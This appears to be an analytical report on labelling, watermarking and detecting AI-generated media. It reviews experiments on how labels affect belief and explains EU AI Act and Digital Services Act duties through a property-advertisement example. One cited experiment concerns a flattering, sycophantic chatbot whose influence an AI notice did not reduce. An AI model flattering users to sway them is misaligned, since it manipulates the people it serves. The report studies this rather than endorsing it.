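Machine-readable marks do better because they are harder to tamper with and leave less work to the viewer. They are still rated only "fair" because detectors are missing or unreliable. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also worry that enthusiasm for a technical fix draws attention away from problems such as targeted political advertising.

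They based the check on desk research and call it "a purely subjective tool". The Washington Examiner wrongly reported, in *Digital detection tools struggle to identify AI-generated content, Mozilla analysis finds*, that it involved a series of tests. The check gives each family of methods a single rating, so metadata that platforms routinely drop gets the same "fair" as a signal inside the pixels.

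In a statement that Mozilla (2024) released with the report, Molavi Vasse'i called the findings "a glass half full, glass half empty moment" and said that the technologies showed promise, particularly together. She added that Meta, Google and Adobe "should not become gatekeepers of content integrity". In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla research reveals AI-generated content labeling falls short* (2024), she asked what should happen once someone has found a deepfake. A platform could flag it, with all the drawbacks of labels, or block it, but then someone has to decide what to block. She said that transparency alone would not be enough to reduce the harm.

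### What labels do to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which people saw posts with AI-made images, some of them labelled. Labels reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger effect would move an average person down to about the 40th percentile of those who saw no label. Labels also made people less willing to share the posts, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

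*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a test in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Of those told that the author was an AI or a human expert, 92% believed the label, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds. It's hard to count this as a failure of the label, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it.

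Video is more worrying. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral offence. A specific warning beforehand weakened the video's influence but did not remove it. Even participants who believed the warning and knew the video was fake thought the person more likely to be guilty. This supports the report's low rating of labels in cases where people most need them to work.

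Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC page. Half of them saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it, and they rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did. The effect is small, but it would also apply to honest users of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 further experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust.

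Research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) has found that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more believable, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. AI labels may have the same effect, which would help forgers who leave them off.

Two of the report's expectations have less support. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh feared that labels would deepen public distrust, but Wang and colleagues found no increase in general concern about misinformation. They tested only one label in one survey, which is weak evidence of what years of labelling might do. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also thought audio labels particularly suitable for chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, a basic AI notice on a flattering chatbot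 made no measurable difference, perhaps because participants already assumed it was software.

### What platforms show and what people can check

A label can't affect anyone unless a platform displays it. Ofcom found that 85% of British adults wanted platforms to label AI content but only 34% had ever seen such a label.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five large platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports better but very uneven results from a smaller audit in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 out of 105.

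The "fair" rating was generous for signed metadata on social media, partly because of how platforms treat it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. The AI Incident Database quotes a test by *The Washington Post*, which made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video might not be real.

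Embedded watermarks better deserve the rating now that the public can check some of them. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a SynthID detector to everyone. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to recognise content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports Google's claim that more than 180 billion items carry the mark, and names OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners. Apple's models should follow "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

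Other detectors are less advanced. The publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 AI companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which Indicator published after new rules took effect in August 2026. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator.

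Google's detector partly addresses the report's complaint about missing tools, but it also gives Google some of the power that Molavi Vasse'i warned about. Google decides which marks the detector looks for and on what terms people may use it, and it bars bulk queries. At launch, the detector covered the tools of only four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a clean result cannot prove that a person made the file. If the maker of the fake video of President Hichilema had used another company's tool, the detector would find nothing, and a Zambian voter who uploaded the video might well take that as a sign that the speech was real.

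## Who must mark and label AI content under European law

Until August 2026, companies in the European Union could largely decide for themselves whether to mark AI-made content. The AI Act now requires it and divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them under their own authority. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh analysed the provisional text of 2 February 2024, in which Article 52(1a) required providers to mark what their systems produce and Article 52(3) required deployers to disclose deepfakes. Both duties are now in Article 50.

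| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers | Mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Tell people that a deepfake is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Give deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
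| Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms and search engines | Consider prominent markings on realistic fakes as one way to reduce risks | 2023 |

Article 50(4) also covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The deployer needn't label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Article 13 covers systems such as the credit model in the earlier loan example. It calls for an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency, and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky complained in 2023 that the word was undefined. The stated purpose of the transparency narrows the meaning a little. The information goes to the bank, but a separate rule, Article 26(11), will require the bank to tell the applicant that it used such a system.

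### What applies in December 2026

The later dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, a deadline that has now passed. Newer systems had to comply immediately. Deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for much longer, to the two dates in Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*.

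Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). When the Commission approved the text on 20 July, it said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now has the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

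Six independent experts also drafted a voluntary code of practice, with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate. Providers who follow the code should generally use several layers of machine-readable marks. A single technique would be enough under the guidelines if it met all the legal requirements, but with several layers a watermark may survive when a platform drops the signed record.

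Signing the code changes how a company proves that it complies. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have done what the code says. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are good enough, and will probably get more requests for information. The European Commission expects it to compare its measures with the code and explain any gaps.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. An estate agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, while a technology company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

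### A living room furnished by AI

Suppose an estate agency photographs an empty living room, uses an AI image tool to add a sofa, a rug and some lamps, and posts the picture on a property portal.

The company behind the image tool is the provider, and it must mark the picture unless the tool only did "standard editing" or left the original substantially unaltered. The European Commission treats cropping, sharpening and small colour corrections as exempt. Inserting an object requires a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture, as adding a sofa to a photograph of a room probably does. Because the exemption depends on the edit, the same tool may have to mark some pictures and not others.

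Besides marking the picture, the provider must make sure that people who may see it have some means of detecting the mark. The provider's marks and detector together must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. The provider may rely on a watermark that the underlying model already adds, but it remains responsible if that watermark is inadequate. Once the tool is on the EU market, these duties apply even if it is free, open source or run by a company outside the EU.

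The agency is the deployer, and its employees are not separate deployers. If it had ordered an advertisement from an outside firm, with no say over how that firm used AI, the outside firm would be the deployer. The agency has to add a visible label only if the picture is a deepfake. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects and places as well as faces and voices. The content must resemble something that exists and "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

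How closely a deepfake must resemble something real is open to argument. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act* gives the example of invented scenes of Germany winning the 2026 World Cup. They probably need no label on a narrow reading, because they show no real person or place, but on a broad reading a resemblance may be enough. The European Commission takes the broad view and includes things that could plausibly exist. The agency would gain little from the narrow reading anyway, because the flat is real.

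It is harder to decide whether the picture misleads. In one of the Commission's examples, a real car in front of an AI-made background is not a deepfake if the advertisement is unlikely to mislead anyone about the car. In another, an AI-made product image is a deepfake if it could mislead people about what the product looks like, for instance by making it more appealing than it is. If a flat is for sale unfurnished, the agency could argue that a sofa added by AI is like the background behind the car and simply helps buyers imagine living there. The argument fails if the tool has drawn the sofa too small, so that the room looks bigger, or covered a damp patch with a bookcase. It also fails if the flat is for rent furnished, because the furniture is then part of the offer.

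The labelling duty can apply even if the agency didn't intend to deceive anyone. The agency also has to consider everyone reasonably likely to see the advertisement, including older people and others who may be easier to mislead. The lighter rules for creative work probably won't apply, since they exclude content that is recognisably just informative or commercial. A caption such as "Furniture added with AI" is easy to add and meets the duty.

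The hidden mark can't replace that caption, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without using a tool. The caption has to be there when they first see the picture, so if the portal shows photographs in its search results, a note at the bottom of the full listing would come too late. The Commission suggests that deployers use contracts with their distribution partners to make sure labels appear. A misleading advertisement is still unlawful under consumer law even if it is labelled.

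A homeowner who uses AI to add furniture to a photograph for a single private sale would probably count as a private user and not have to label the picture, although the tool's provider would still have to mark it. If the agency made its picture before 2 August 2026, it doesn't have to go back and label it.

The portal has no duty under the AI Act to label the picture if it only displays it. The Commission "strongly" encourages such companies to preserve marks and labels but does not require them to. The portal would become a provider if it offered its own AI furnishing tool under its own name.

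If the agency also posts the picture on Instagram, the Digital Services Act becomes relevant, because Instagram is one of the very large platforms that must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. The European Commission describes the prominent markings on realistic fakes in Article 35(1)(k) as one of several measures a platform may adopt, so Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh overstate the rule when they write that it "requires" them. A single picture of a furnished living room is also very unlikely to pose a systemic risk. The rule applies to fakes made with any tool, although they describe it as being about AI.

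### What the 2024 report recommended

Molavi Vasse'i published the two reports analysing these rules before the EU adopted the final Act in June 2024. The draft that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh analysed already contained the main duties, so agreement between the law and the 2024 recommendations does not show that the recommendations influenced it.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's first demand was that disclosure be mandatory, because people who mean to deceive will not volunteer it. But a fraudster can also ignore a duty to label. The argument is much stronger for marks that the tool adds automatically, because the fraudster then has to find a way to remove them. Voluntary marking was patchy. *Missing the Mark*, a 2025 study by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, found adequate watermarking in only a minority of 50 widely used image generators. The law now requires both marks and deepfake labels but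 leaves the choice of technique open. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had praised the Digital Services Act for similar flexibility.

They also wanted machine-readable marks to come first, to spare users the work. Article 50 comes close, because providers must mark nearly everything their systems generate, including an AI-written description of the flat, while deployers must label only deepfakes and some texts on public matters.

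They argued that responsibility should lie primarily with whoever generates the content and secondarily with the platform that distributes it, because preventing harm means stopping harmful content from spreading. The Act adopts the first part of this view but is much weaker on platforms, as the property portal shows. A provider can comply fully with the law and still have its mark disappear before the content reaches the viewer.

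The law now covers much of what the report recommended on detectors, which was that they be unbiased, widely available and based on a global standard. The European Commission says that a mark without a means of detection does not comply. Detection results must be readable by people, and providers should use publicly available standard detectors, ideally ones that run on a person's own device. Until such standards exist for watermarks, a provider may offer its own detector if it works with those of other companies. Otherwise, a person who wanted to check content would have to guess which company's tool made it and try one detector after another.

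The transition period was still running when Indicator and WITNESS looked for companies' detectors, so the lack of one was not necessarily a breach for an older system. Since 2 December, the transition period no longer covers those systems. The bias that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh worried about is a smaller problem with these detectors, because they look for a known mark.

The guidelines closely match their warning about tracking creators. According to the European Commission, marks should record how someone made the content, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of edits. This protection limits what victims of deepfakes can learn. A mark might have shown which company's tool produced the fake video of President Hichilema, but not who was behind it.

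Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh proposed "slow AI", in which companies would test labelling and detection and deal with a system's possible harms before releasing it. The Act is less demanding. A new system must meet the transparency rules when it goes on the market, but authorities enforce them afterwards, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Older systems could run for four more months without the required marks.

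The EU has gone further than disclosure for sexual deepfakes, which humiliate the victim even when labelled. The omnibus prohibits AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. The EU also bans the sale of general image tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do this, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards, which might include filtering or training the model to refuse. A provider can only know whether its safeguards work by testing them, so this rule is probably the closest the law comes to "slow AI".

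The report's most original proposal is to include citizens in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies try out new technology, and to use them to test the rules themselves. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh objected that sandboxes mainly help companies reach the market sooner. They argued that lawmakers are expected to write a perfect rule at the first attempt, and that an ineffective one can block better ideas for years. Such a sandbox might show the furnished living room to several groups of flat hunters, with a different label for each group, and ask them what they thought was really in the flat. If most people missed the label, lawmakers would change the requirement before imposing it on everyone.

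The Act's sandboxes are mainly for developing and testing systems under supervision, although learning about regulation is among their aims. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, whether inside or outside a sandbox, which would complicate the experiment with the flat hunters. Showing one group the picture without a label would need another legal basis, which the separate exemption for systems used only for scientific research might provide.

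Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also hoped the law would be revised regularly in a "regulatory safe space", where a proposed change wouldn't set off heavy lobbying for deregulation. The omnibus shows that the EU can revise the Act quickly. But the EU justifies the new timetable by citing late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected, whereas Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted evidence about whether a rule protects people.

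Public education was another of their priorities, because many people don't understand what a label or watermark means. The AI Act's literacy rule covers the staff of providers and deployers. The omnibus weakened it, so companies that once had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI now have to take measures to support staff learning.

### The case against mandates

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposes compulsory labelling of AI content. It argues that people who want to deceive will evade the rules, that watermarks are too easy to remove, and that whether AI made something is a poor indicator of whether it does harm. It wants publishers to adopt provenance standards voluntarily and governments to address specific harms directly.

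Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh agree that evasion and removal are real problems, and they also want more specific measures against particular harms. But they argue that because deceivers can't be relied on to label their content, the duty should fall on the companies that make the tools, and marks should be combined with detectors, education and other laws.

The property advertisement shows why the think tank's point about harm is strong. If a photographer adds the same sofa by hand in ordinary editing software, the picture misleads buyers just as much, but Article 50 doesn't apply. Consumer law applies whichever tool the photographer used. The Digital Services Act rule also covers both kinds of fake, but only on the largest platforms.

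The exemption for private users narrows the mandate further. The European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media among the uses that need no label. Disclosure then depends on the provider's hidden mark, and on a platform or viewer checking for it. Someone who runs an open-source model at home may be able to switch the mark off.

The mandate is still useful despite these limits. It works best on organisations that an authority can identify and fine, such as the estate agency, and on tools whose makers want to sell in Europe. It also catches deceivers who use a popular tool and leave the mark in place. How much deception this prevents depends on how many of them switch to other tools, and on whether platforms with no duty to preserve the marks do so anyway.
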